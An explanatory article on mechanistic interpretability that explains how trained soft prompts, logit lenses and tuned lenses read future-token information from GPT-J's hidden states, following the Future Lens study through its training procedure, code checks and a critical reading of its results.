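# Training soft prompts to read the layers of a transformer language model

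## Hidden states, layers and soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trainable vectors that a language model receives in place of the embeddings of real words. Training changes these vectors but not the model's weights. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used soft prompts to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a new copy of it for each. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, trained soft prompts to bring out what a single internal vector of a model contains, with a separate prompt for each layer.

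The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. It relies on a few properties of the transformer, the dominant architecture for language models.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are often whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Pal and colleagues worked with GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and used the example prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". The prompt has six tokens if each word counts as one.

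An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks, of which GPT-J has 28. Each layer produces a new vector of the same length for every token, called the hidden state. "The hidden state at 'in', layer 14" is therefore one list of 4,096 numbers, and the six tokens and 28 layers of the example give 168 such lists. Some authors call a hidden state an activation or a representation, and use "residual stream" for the whole column of states at one token.

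A layer does not replace the state it receives. It adds to it. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in full, the states after layer l are

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention module and mₗ the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP works on each token separately, and researchers credit it with much of the recall of facts. The formula leaves out some normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors.

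Attention in these models lets a token's state draw only on its own earlier layers and on the states of earlier tokens. The state at "Madison" is therefore the same whether the text continues with "Square Garden" or "Avenue", while the state at "in" can hold information from all six tokens. This makes the last token of a prompt the natural place to look for what the model is about to write.

After layer 28, the decoder normalises the final state and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one score, or logit, for each of the 50,400 entries in GPT-J's vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. At "in", the most probable token is "New". The model then appends "New" to the text and runs again, which yields "York". Pal and colleagues count these steps from zero, so N=0 is the immediate next token ("New") and N=1 is the one after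 it ("York"). The model has to produce only "New" from the final state at "in", but Pal and colleagues set out to test whether some state at that token already contains "York".

### Scoring a reader against the model

The decoder gives a reading of the last layer's states and of no others. A reader for an earlier layer has to supply its own probability distribution over the vocabulary, and researchers judge it by how closely that distribution matches the one the model finally produces. Suppose a vocabulary of three tokens, and two readers applied to some middle-layer state at "in":

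| | Model's output | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "Manhattan" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from the model | | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| Precision@1 | | 1 | 0 |
| Surprisal | | 0.357 | 1.609 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. It is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the reader's. For Reader A, this is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.0851. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the reader gives too little probability to tokens the model favours. Exchanging p and q changes the result, from 0.373 to 0.405 for Reader B. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats. KL divergence changes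 smoothly with the reader's probabilities, so it can serve as a training loss, the quantity that training reduces.

The other two scores depend only on the reader's top token. Pal and colleagues took both from *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023). Precision@1 is the share of cases in which the reader's top token is also the model's top token, so Reader A scores 1, Reader B scores 0, and the average is 50%. Precision@k is the share in which the reader's top token is among the model's top k, so B would score 1 at k=2. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reader's top token, and lower is better. B's top token is "Manhattan", so its surprisal is −ln 0.20, or 1.609. If its top token were "the", its precision@1 would still be 0, but its surprisal would rise to 2.303.

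These scores measure agreement with the model, not with the truth, so a reader that reproduces the model's mistake gets the best possible score. When the model is unsure, even the best choice has a surprisal above zero. Reader A made the best choice and still scores 0.357, because the model gave "New" a probability of only 0.70. Average surprisals from two different sets of text are therefore not directly comparable.

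### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Training does not directly push intermediate states to be legible. As Yom Din and colleagues observe, the training loss acts directly on the final states and shapes earlier ones only through their effect on later ones. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, illustrates this with a hypothetical transformer in which each layer first rotates all its vectors by some arbitrary angle and the effect is undone further on. No information would be lost and the output would be the same, but the unembedding would turn every state except the last into nonsense.

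Real transformers do not go that far. Since each layer adds to the state it receives, leaving the coordinates alone is the easy course, and the states stay roughly in one format from layer to layer. The post exploited this with a very simple trick, the logit lens, which applies the model's own decoder to an intermediate state as though it were the final one:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) U

Here LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation and U is its unembedding matrix; a softmax then gives probabilities. Using the formula amounts to assuming that the layers after l add nothing. In a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the readings often went from nonsense in the earliest layers to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses well before the final layer. For the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the reading at some layers was "oreceptor" before it changed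 to the correct "oregressive".

The logit lens works badly on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that it failed to produce plausible predictions from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also found that it systematically favours some vocabulary items. Averaged over many texts, its distribution at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B was 4 to 5 bits from that of the final layer. By the same measure, the outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters are only 0.0068 bits apart.

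"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" attributes the logit lens's problems partly to representational drift. The distribution of the hidden states changes with depth, and the more layers separate two states, the more their formats differ. A few dimensions with very large variance, which appear at some layers and not at others, add to the problem. Later layers may also add a sizeable constant on average, which the logit lens sets to zero.

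The tuned lens corrects for both with a trained matrix Aₗ and a trained vector bₗ for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix translates from the coordinates of layer l to those the decoder expects, and the vector stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers. Belrose and colleagues initialise Aₗ as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens starts out much like a logit lens, and then train the lens to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and its own. The resulting readings had much less bias than the logit lens's and were closer to the model's output. Yom Din and colleagues independently developed a similar method, which uses linear regression to fit a matrix that maps intermediate states to final ones. In a 48-layer GPT-2, it beat direct decoding on precision@1 by more than 20% at every layer up to the 44th. A linear map does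 little more than change coordinates, so gains of this size suggest that the states already contained much of the information and the logit lens had missed it.

Lenses and soft prompts both require a choice of training target. A lens trained to predict the actual next word of the text could learn facts about language that the model never learned, and those facts would then wrongly appear to be in the hidden state. Training the lens to match the model's own output does not reward learning such facts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) is an exception because it deliberately trains tuned lenses on the true distribution, and it warns that such a lens may surface mechanisms the model does not use.

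Both lenses remain in use, mostly with stated reservations. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, is typical in limiting its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. Even a clear reading shows only that someone can decode "New" from the state at "in", not whether the later layers use that part of the state. Barez and colleagues stress this limitation for the whole family of methods. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore pairs its logit-lens readings with interventions, in which the experimenters alter the state and watch the effect.

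In their usual form, both lenses translate a state into a prediction of only the next token, so they aren't designed to detect "York" in the Madison Square Garden example.

### Soft prompts and prefix tuning

A lens uses a matrix to read a hidden state, whereas a readout prompt uses the frozen model's own layers. The experimenter copies the hidden state into a second run of the model, and a soft prompt trained for the purpose steers that run towards expressing what the state contains.

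Lester and colleagues define a soft prompt as a matrix P with p rows and e columns, where p is the length of the prompt and e is the width of the model's embeddings. The model embeds the n tokens of the ordinary input as a matrix X with n rows. Stacking P on X gives [P; X], which has p + n rows and goes through the layers like any other input. Training backpropagates the output error through the frozen layers to the input and updates only P, so the number of trained values is p × e. For GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, a prompt of ten vectors has 40,960 trained values.

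A written prompt is a special case of a soft prompt in which each vector must be a row of the embedding table, one of some 50,000 fixed points. In general, a soft prompt's vectors may lie anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space. This freedom makes soft prompts more powerful, but nobody can check what one instructs a model to do by reading it. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary items nearest to their trained vectors, they found coherent clusters such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", but the prompts made little sense as sequences.

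Prefix tuning, introduced in Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), is similar to soft prompting in that it freezes the model and adds positions in front of the input. With a soft prompt, layer 1 computes its states at those positions from P, and each later layer computes its own from the layer below. Prefix tuning overrides these states with trained vectors in every layer, which gives more control. On a task of writing restaurant descriptions from tables of data, Li and Liang's prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written texts, compared with 62.2 for ten trained input vectors alone. Lester and colleagues found that input vectors were sufficient for large enough models, matching full retraining on a set of language-understanding tasks at 11 billion parameters. The two results come from different models and tasks, and neither concerns reading hidden states.

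The terminology in this area is loose. Hugging Face's guide *Soft prompts* lists prefix tuning as one kind of soft prompt, and Pal and colleagues call their own trained vectors a "prefix". Their equations show that the ten trained vectors enter at the input, in place of word embeddings. They also give each prompt a layer number, which records the hidden state it is used to read, although a reader who knows prefix tuning will naturally take "a prompt for each layer" to mean vectors inserted at each layer. GPT-J thus has 28 separate readout prompts. To read the state at "in" after layer 14, one loads only the prompt trained for layer 14, whereas a single prefix in Li and Liang's sense would act at all 28 layers in the same run.

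Pal and colleagues mention only one difference from prefix tuning, which is in how the prompt is trained. Li and Liang found direct updates to the prefix unstable, so they generated it with an auxiliary network and discarded the network afterwards. Pal and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, which in their experience produced a significantly better prompt.

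## Setting up and training a readout prompt for one layer

Reading a hidden state with the model's own layers takes two forward passes. The source run processes the original text and produces the hidden state. The reading run processes a prompt, and partway through, the experimenter replaces the state at the prompt's last position with the one from the source run. Pal and colleagues did this first with hand-written prompts, which need no training, and then with trained vectors in place of the words. The replacement step is the same in both versions but easier to follow with a prompt made of words.

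### The fixed prompt

Suppose the source text is "Madison Square Garden is located in" and the layer of interest is 14. The experimenter runs the text through GPT-J and stores the 4,096 numbers at "in" after layer 14. The reading run then begins on an unrelated text, such as:

Hello! Could you please tell me more about "

Nothing in this text suggests New York. The model computes layers 1 to 14 as usual, the experimenter replaces the state at the quotation mark with the stored one, and the model then computes layers 15 to 28. If the model writes "New" but would have written something else without the replacement, the stored state caused the change.

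The state goes back in at the depth it came from, so layer 15 receives a vector in roughly its usual input format. But the context is different, because from this position layer 15 now attends to the states of "Hello! Could you please" instead of those of "Madison Square Garden".

Researchers still use this kind of transplant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes states from a run in which the model reasons step by step and puts them, again at the same layer, into the final position of a prompt that asks only for the answer. The weights and the prompt do not change, and the model always picks its most probable token, so any change in the answer comes from the transplanted state.

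To test for tokens further ahead, the experimenter adds the earlier ones after the prompt in the reading run, using "New" when the target is "York" and "New York" when the target is "City". In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Opening AI's Black Box*, Pal explains that a reader that gets one token wrong will almost certainly get the following ones wrong too. Supplying the right tokens lets the experimenter score each lookahead separately. However, "New" makes "York" a likely guess even without the state, so the experimenter also needs a no-state control, the same run without the transplant, to separate the state's contribution from that of the supplied tokens.

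Pal and colleagues tested four fixed prompts:

- the "Hello!" text above
- The concepts in this hidden state listed are: (
- The multi-tokens present here are "
- an end-of-text marker, then: This state is describing about the following concept:

Each one ends on a punctuation mark that leads the model to predict some content next, and the transplant replaces the state at that mark. Pal recalls in the interview that she also tried very short texts ending in an opening bracket, and that none of her attempts worked well. She suspects that the prompts were too general to draw out future tokens specifically.

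A fixed prompt's failure is hard to interpret because the state may not contain "York", or may contain it in a form that the prompt does not bring out. Pal and colleagues introduced the trained prompt to deal with the second possibility.

### The training procedure

Let x[1] to x[T] be the tokens of the source text and x[T+1], x[T+2] and so on the tokens with which the model continues it. Let c[1] to c[M] be the trainable vectors of the prompt, and h[t, l] the hidden state at position t after layer l. Training a prompt for layer l and lookahead N repeats these steps over many source texts:

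1. Run the frozen model on x[1] to x[T+N]. Store the state s = h[T, l] and the output distribution y at the last position.
2. Start the reading run with c[1] to c[M] in place of word embeddings, followed by the ordinary embeddings of x[T+1] to x[T+N]. At N=0 no tokens follow the prompt.
3. After layer l, overwrite the state at position M with s, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Take the output distribution ŷ at position M+N and compute its KL divergence from y.
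5. Backpropagate the divergence to c[1] to c[M] and adjust these vectors. Leave the model's weights alone.

One source run supplies both s and y. The tokens after x[T] cannot affect the state at x[T], because attention only looks back.

If G stands for the whole model, the two distributions and the objective are

y = G(x[1], …, x[T+N])

ŷ = G(c[1], …, c[M], x[T+1], …, x[T+N] ‖ h[M, l] := s)

minimise KL(y ‖ ŷ) over c[1], …, c[M]

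where the part after the double bar describes the transplant. The same procedure in pseudocode, for one text at a time, is:

```
freeze the model
c = M trainable vectors of width 4096

for each source text x[1..T] with continuation x[T+1..T+N]:

    # source run, without gradients
    run the model on x[1..T+N]
    s = state at position T after layer l
    y = output distribution at position T+N

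    # reading run
    z = c[1..M], then embeddings of x[T+1..T+N]
    for k = 1 to L:
        z = layer_k(z)
        if k == l:
            z[M] = s
    q = softmax(decoder(z[M+N]))

    loss = sum over the vocabulary of y * ln(y / q)
    backpropagate loss to c
    update c
```

Every reading run is M+N positions long, regardless of the source text's length, so reading runs can be batched without padding, though source runs still need it.

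Pal and colleagues write the loss as KL(ŷ; y), with the reader's distribution first. This notation doesn't specify the direction of the divergence. The version above weights each token by the model's probability, which fits their stated aim of maximising the probability of the model's own continuation. PyTorch's KL function also computes this version when given the two distributions in the order they write them. Comparing loss values with theirs requires first checking the direction in their code.

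A soft prompt influences a model rather indirectly. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which trains soft prompts for models that process images and text, compares them with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable modules to every layer. In both methods the error signal travels back through the same frozen layers, but LoRA can make a correction at each layer, while a soft prompt can change only at the input, after the signal has crossed them all. This makes a soft prompt the weaker tool for changing what a model does. That weakness is somewhat useful here, because the aim is to find out what the frozen layers can already extract from a state, and a method that altered those layers could teach them something new.

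### One training step on "New York City"

For the Madison Square Garden text, T = 6, and this example uses l = 14, N = 1 and M = 10. The source run processes seven tokens, "Madison Square Garden is located in New". The experimenter stores the state after layer 14 at "in" (position 6) and the output distribution at "New" (position 7), where "York" is the most probable token.

The reading run has eleven positions, with the ten prompt vectors at positions 1 to 10 and "New" at position 11. After layer 14, the stored state replaces the state the model computed at position 10. The output at position 11 is the reader's prediction for the token after "New". "York" does not appear in the input of either run.

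With invented probabilities, the comparison might look like this early in training:

| | Model (y) | Reader (ŷ) | ŷ − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "York" | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| "Jersey" | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| all other tokens | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 |

If we treat the other tokens as one, the loss is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.795. The last column is the gradient of this loss with respect to the reader's logits. Raising the logit of "York" and lowering the others reduces the loss.

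The logits depend on the state at "New" after layer 28, which depends on the states that "New" attended to in all the layers below. Backpropagation follows these connections down to the ten prompt vectors and gives a gradient for each of their 40,960 numbers. It does not continue into the source run, because s enters the reading run as a constant. Training then moves each number a small step against its gradient. If the reader's probabilities change to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 as a result, the loss falls to 0.454.

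The next step uses the same ten vectors on another text, perhaps one about chemistry, where a prompt that only favoured "York" would do badly. The vectors have to improve predictions across thousands of unrelated texts. They can lower the loss by helping the later layers use the transplanted state or by helping the model guess from the supplied token alone.

### The settings and the reasons for them

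Pal and colleagues report these settings for GPT-J:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Prompt length M | 10 vectors |
| Number of prompts | 28, one for each layer |
| Training data | 10,000 token positions from the Pile |
| Test data | 1,000 further positions, with 535 preceding tokens on average |
| Filter | only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly |
| Lookahead in training | N=1 for the main results; N=0, 2 and 3 for comparison |

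The trained prompt has a length of ten to match the fixed prompts. The "Hello!" text, for example, has ten tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. With equal lengths, any advantage of the trained prompt comes from the content of its vectors. Pal's co-author David Bau says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the team tried other lengths, saw no sign of a large difference and settled on a fairly short prompt.

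Training a separate prompt for each layer takes 28 runs, but it makes sense because the task changes with depth. The prompt for layer 5 works with early-layer states, and the model has 23 layers left to use them. The prompt for layer 25 works with states in a different format, and the model has only three layers left.

The hidden states come from text in the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection on which GPT-J was trained. Pal and colleagues drew 100,000 positions to train linear readers, which map a hidden state directly to a prediction, and used 10,000 of those positions to train the prompts. The smaller sample is reasonable because a prompt has far fewer values to fit. A linear map from one GPT-J state to another has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, some 410 times as many as a ten-vector prompt. Pal says she stored the texts rather than the states and collected the state at the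 required layer during training.

The filter has a larger effect on what the results mean, because it removes from both the training and test data every position where the model was about to predict the wrong next token. Pal and colleagues introduced it to simplify their analysis, and it does make the supplied tokens unambiguous at N=1, where the token that follows the prompt is both the model's prediction and the actual next token of the text. At N=2 and N=3 the two can differ, and Pal and colleagues use the model's prediction in their equations. But a prompt trained on the filtered data has not been trained to read states that precede a mistake, and the test scores do not show how well it would read them. Someone who wants to use the method on a model's errors should include them in the training data, or at least test on them separately.

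Pal and colleagues trained prompts at lookaheads of N=0, 1, 2 and 3, and tested each prompt at all four. The prompts trained at N=1 worked best and carried over surprisingly well to the other lookaheads, while prompts trained at the other lookaheads did poorly at N=1. They therefore used N=1 prompts for their main results, including the scores for N=0 and N=3. They don't explain the asymmetry. It may arise partly because at N=2 the supplied tokens "New York" already make what comes next much easier to predict, so training does less to make the prompt draw on the state. Prompts trained at N=0 do poorly for a simpler reason, which is that the structure of the reading run leaves one of their ten vectors untrained.

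The paper doesn't specify the initialisation, learning rate or number of epochs. Its project page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), links to the source code, the dataset and a trained soft prompt. A faithful reproduction should take the missing settings from there.

Anyone training a prompt for a different model has to choose their own settings. The prompt vectors are commonly initialised either at random, as in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025), or from a text whose tokens the embedding table turns into vectors, as *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes. If a readout prompt starts from one of the fixed prompts, the reader's score before the first update is exactly that of the fixed prompt, so any later difference is due to training. The vectors also have a realistic size from the start. Random vectors avoid tying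 the result to a particular wording, and several random starts show how much the outcome varies. The learning rate and the number of epochs are best chosen on texts kept apart from both the training and the test data, and separately for a few early, middle and late layers, since the gradient takes different routes at different depths.

Pal reports that the team tried to convert a successful prompt back into words but got what she calls gibberish, so they kept the vectors.

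### What the prompt and the state can influence

We can work out which parts of the reading run can affect which output from Pal and colleagues' equations and the rule that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, though they do not do this themselves. *Patchscopes* (2024), which describes a broader family of such transplants, calls the spread of information from the overwritten position to other positions and layers an important factor in how well a prompt works. For a readout prompt, we can list exactly the routes this information can take.

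The derivation requires only that attention is backward-looking and that the state at position M after layer l is s, whatever the model had computed there before.

At N=0, the output comes from position M. The vector c[M] determines what the model computes at that position in layers 1 to l, but the transplant then overwrites the result. c[M] also cannot act through positions 1 to M−1, because they come before it and cannot attend to it. It therefore has no effect on the output, and its gradient is exactly zero. In a ten-vector prompt, only nine vectors can affect the output at N=0. For the same reason, replacing the final quotation mark of the "Hello!" prompt with any other token would not change the N=0 result.

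At N=0, the vectors c[1] to c[M−1] have an effect only above the transplant. In layers l+1 to L, position M attends to the states at the earlier positions, which depend on these vectors. In layers 1 to l, the vectors have only an indirect influence, by shaping those states.

At N=1 or more, the output comes from a supplied token further on, such as "New" at position 11. The model processes this token through every layer. In layers 1 to l, the token can attend at position M to the states the model computed from the prompt, including c[M]. From layer l+1 onwards, it can attend there to s and the states later layers compute from it. So c[M] does receive a gradient at N=1, and the source state can reach the output only through attention in layers l+1 to L.

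| | Effect of c[1] to c[M−1] | Effect of c[M] | Effect of the source state s |
|---|---|---|---|
| N=0 | through attention in layers l+1 to L | none | direct, at position M |
| N≥1 | through attention in all layers | through attention in layers 1 to l | through attention in layers l+1 to L |
| N=0, l = L | none | none | s alone determines the output |
| N≥1, l = L | through attention in all layers | through attention in all layers | none |

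The last two rows describe a transplant after the final layer, where only the decoder remains and works on each position separately. At N=0, the decoder receives s and returns the model's original distribution regardless of the prompt. At N=1, the output depends only on the prompt and the supplied token, not on s. Training a prompt for this case still reduces the loss, but only by improving the prediction of the next token from "New".

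The table also shows why prompts trained at N=0 are at a disadvantage at other values of N. Their last vector still has its initial value when they are tested at N=1, where it affects the output.

The vectors c[1] to c[M−1] come before the transplanted state, so they can't attend to it, and at each layer their states are the same for every source text. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* places its soft prompt after the input text so that the trained vectors can attend to the input. In a readout prompt, the trained vectors instead provide a fixed context, which position M and the supplied tokens after it combine with the transplanted state.

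The later the transplant, the fewer layers remain in which later tokens can attend to the transplanted state. In GPT-J, "New" can attend to it in fourteen layers if the transplant happens after layer 14, in one if it happens after layer 27, and in none if it happens after layer 28. Accuracy at N≥1 therefore has to drop to the level of a reader without the state by layer 28, even if the last state still contains "York". In the interview, Bau takes the decline in the trained prompts' accuracy at late layers as a sign that these layers erase information about future tokens. They may well do so, but the lack of remaining layers would also lower accuracy.

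### Layer numbering and checks on the code

All of this assumes that "layer l" means the state after block l. The paper's equations define it that way, and Pal and colleagues trained prompts for layers 1 to 28. Under that definition, the transplant at layer 28 should always reproduce the model's own top token at N=0. But their best precision@1 at N=0, which occurs at the last layer, is 97.0% for both the trained and the fixed prompts.

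A score below 100% suggests that something still happened to the state after the transplant, as it would if "layer 28" in the code meant the input of the last block. But the two kinds of prompt have the same accuracy and the same surprisal, 0.6, as expected if the prompt had no influence. An error that affects both kinds of prompt equally would explain both observations. For instance, some software returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation, so transplanting it would normalise it twice. The paper also refers once to generating the token at the "penultimate layer", which does not match its equations. The numbering therefore remains uncertain until someone checks the released code, and a layer number from the paper could be off by one.

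An off-by-one error is easy to make in one's own code too, since many programs count layers from zero and list the embeddings as an additional state at the front. The derivation gives some tests that need no training and take a few minutes:

- Transplant after the last block at N=0. The output should equal the source run's distribution up to rounding error, with any prompt.
- Keep the transplant after the last block and set N=1. Replacing s with the state from another text should leave the output unchanged.
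- Choose a middle layer and N=0, and inspect the gradient of c[M]. It should be exactly zero. At N=1 it should not be.
- Transplant a state into the run it came from, at its own position and layer. The output should not change at all.

If the gradient of c[M] is not zero at N=0, the transplant has probably missed its position or its layer. Position errors are common when the model generates several tokens. Most software then stores the earlier positions and processes only the newest token at each step, so an instruction to overwrite "the last position" changes the prompt on the first step and the generated tokens afterwards. The transplant should happen at position M, once if the software stores earlier positions and at every step if it recomputes the whole sequence.

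Pal did her transplants with BauKit, Bau's tool for recording and replacing states inside a model. She recommends its successor, nnsight, where a transplant takes a few lines of code.

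## What the trained prompts recovered from GPT-J

Pal and colleagues' 2023 results all come from GPT-J. Their best readout prompt used a single hidden state from the middle of the model, plus the token that follows it, and correctly predicted the token after that in 48.4% of test cases. The bigram baseline, which counts which tokens tend to follow which, scored 20.1%.

### The test and the four readers

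GPT-J correctly predicts the token that follows each of the 1,000 test positions. About 42% of the positions end on a lower-case token that begins with a space, such as " sense", 12% on a lower-case fragment with no leading space, such as "ension", and 16% on punctuation. With 1,000 cases, a score near 48% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

Pal and colleagues compared four readers:

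- The readout prompts are those trained at N=1, whatever the lookahead in the test.
- The fixed prompts are the four hand-written texts.
- The linear map to the hidden state turns a state at layer l into an estimate of the final-layer state N tokens later. GPT-J's own decoder then converts the estimate into probabilities.
- The linear map to the vocabulary skips the decoder and produces all 50,400 logits directly, which takes about 206 million weights.

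Both linear maps extend the tuned lens to later tokens. Pal and colleagues trained a separate map of each kind for every layer and lookahead distance, 112 of each. The maps receive only the hidden state, while both kinds of prompt also receive the tokens between the state and the target, so the comparison is not entirely even.

| Reader | Precision@1 (%), N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 | Surprisal, N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
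|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Linear map to the hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 0.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 0.9 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 14.2 |

Each number is the reader's best result over the layers, so the numbers in one row can come from different layers. Pal and colleagues don't mention a separate set of texts for choosing the layer. If they chose it on the test set, all the scores are slightly too high.

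At N=0 the readers score about the same, except for the linear map to the vocabulary, which scores lower. This is probably because the map has to learn what GPT-J's decoder does from 100,000 examples.

At N=1 the readout prompt beats the better linear map by 19 points, despite having far fewer trained values and a tenth of the training data. It beats the fixed prompt by nearly 28 points, even though both receive the same state and the same supplied token. The fixed prompt's 20.8% is barely above the bigram baseline, which Pal and colleagues compiled from 900,000 documents. They don't say whether the baseline predicts "York" from "New" or from "in". Predicting it from "New" would be the fairer comparison, since the prompts also receive "New".

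As the lookahead grows, the linear maps get worse, while the fixed prompt gets better, probably because it is given extra tokens. The readout prompt's scores stay roughly level, and its rise from 43.7% at N=2 to 46.9% at N=3 is small enough to be chance.

Pal and colleagues also report that the readout prompt's precision@1 is on average 24.8% higher than the best baseline's, with similar figures for precision@5 and precision@10. They don't say what they averaged over. The leads over the strongest other reader in the table of best results are smaller and safer to quote, at 19.2 points for N=1, 13.7 for N=2 and 10.4 for N=3.

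Surprisal shows how bad the wrong answers are. If the logarithms are natural, the readout prompt's 4.5 at N=1 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1%, and the fixed prompt's 8.8 to about 0.015%. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary would give every token a surprisal of 10.8, and the linear maps average more than that even with their correct answers included. Their wrong answers tend to be tokens to which GPT-J assigns almost no probability. The readout prompt's mistakes are much more plausible, perhaps because the later layers of a working language model produce them.

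### Accuracy across the layers

The readout prompt's accuracy at N=1 rises to a peak at layer 14, halfway through the model, and then declines, partly because later transplants leave fewer layers after them. Pal and colleagues found the same middle-layer peak for later tokens in general. Accuracy at N=0 instead peaks at the last layer, where the decoder normally reads the state.

The two linear maps score about equally well across the layers. Reusing GPT-J's decoder helps only slightly, and only near the end of the model. This led Pal and colleagues to try methods that reuse more of the model than its decoder.

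### Which positions are easiest to read

Pal and colleagues grouped the N=1 results at layer 14 by the type of the last token in the source text, whose state they transplanted. The number of positions in each group can be calculated from its share of the 1,000 test cases.

| Last token | Positions | Vocabulary map (%) | Hidden-state map (%) | Fixed prompt (%) | Readout prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
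| Lower case, no space | 120 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| Lower case, with space | 420 | 26.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 51.9 |
| Upper case, no space | 24 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Upper case, with space | 19 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 10.5 | 31.6 |
| Under 4 characters | 578 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 46.9 |
| 4 or more characters | 422 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 52.1 |
| Punctuation | 157 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 16.6 | 47.8 |
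| Numerical | 24 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 33.3 |

The groups overlap, and "upper case" seems to mean entirely in capitals, judging by examples such as "TABLE" and " USA".

In Pal and colleagues' table, the readout prompt scores 23.3% on upper-case tokens without a space, below both linear maps, although their text says it beats the maps in every category. The gap to either map is only about one token out of 24, so it hardly matters in practice. The 23.3% may also be a misprint, because no whole number of correct answers out of 24 gives that figure. Eight correct answers would give 33.3% and make the text right. The 26.3% next to it doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 24 either, so the row is best not used as evidence.

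In the larger, more informative groups, the readout prompt roughly doubles the better linear map's score after lower-case tokens with a space and after tokens of four or more characters. It leads by only about seven points after lower-case fragments without a space. Pal and colleagues suggest that the state contains information about how to complete long words, which GPT-J's later layers can extract but a linear map can't. The table doesn't test this directly, because it sorts cases by the token before the prediction, and many of the tokens in the best group, such as " sense" and " tests", are already complete words.

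The breakdown also favours the readout prompt somewhat, because it uses layer 14, which is the best layer for that prompt but not for the linear maps. The two length groups cover the whole test set, so we can calculate each reader's overall score at this layer. The hidden-state map scores 24.7%, compared with 29.2% at its best layer, and the vocabulary map scores 25.4%, compared with 27.5%. The readout prompt scores 49.1%, slightly more than its reported best of 48.4%, so the two tables don't agree perfectly.

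Accuracy depends much more on the model's confidence than on the type of token. At N=1, the readout prompt's accuracy was:

| Model's confidence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26 |
| 30–60% | 57 |
| 60–90% | 77 |
| 90–100% | 95 |

The same trend appears at N=2 and N=3. Pal and colleagues conclude that a user can generally trust the predicted tokens when the model is confident. Confidence also explains much of the overall score. For the average to be 48.4%, more than a quarter of the test positions must be in the lowest-confidence group, where no token is clearly the most probable and GPT-J's top token is easy to miss. The confident predictions include many tokens that are easy to guess from the previous one, so an accuracy of 95% doesn't mean that the hidden state supplied the answer in 95% of these cases.

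Both examples in the paper, "Madison Square Garden" and "Marty McFly", are names, so the method might work only for memorised phrases like these. Pal and colleagues tested named entities of several tokens separately and found accuracies of 44%, 42% and 37% at N=1, 2 and 3. They call this "similar or slightly lower" than the overall result, which is fair for N=1 and N=2, but at N=3 accuracy is about ten points lower. They don't give the number of named entities, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign that names are easier to read than other text.

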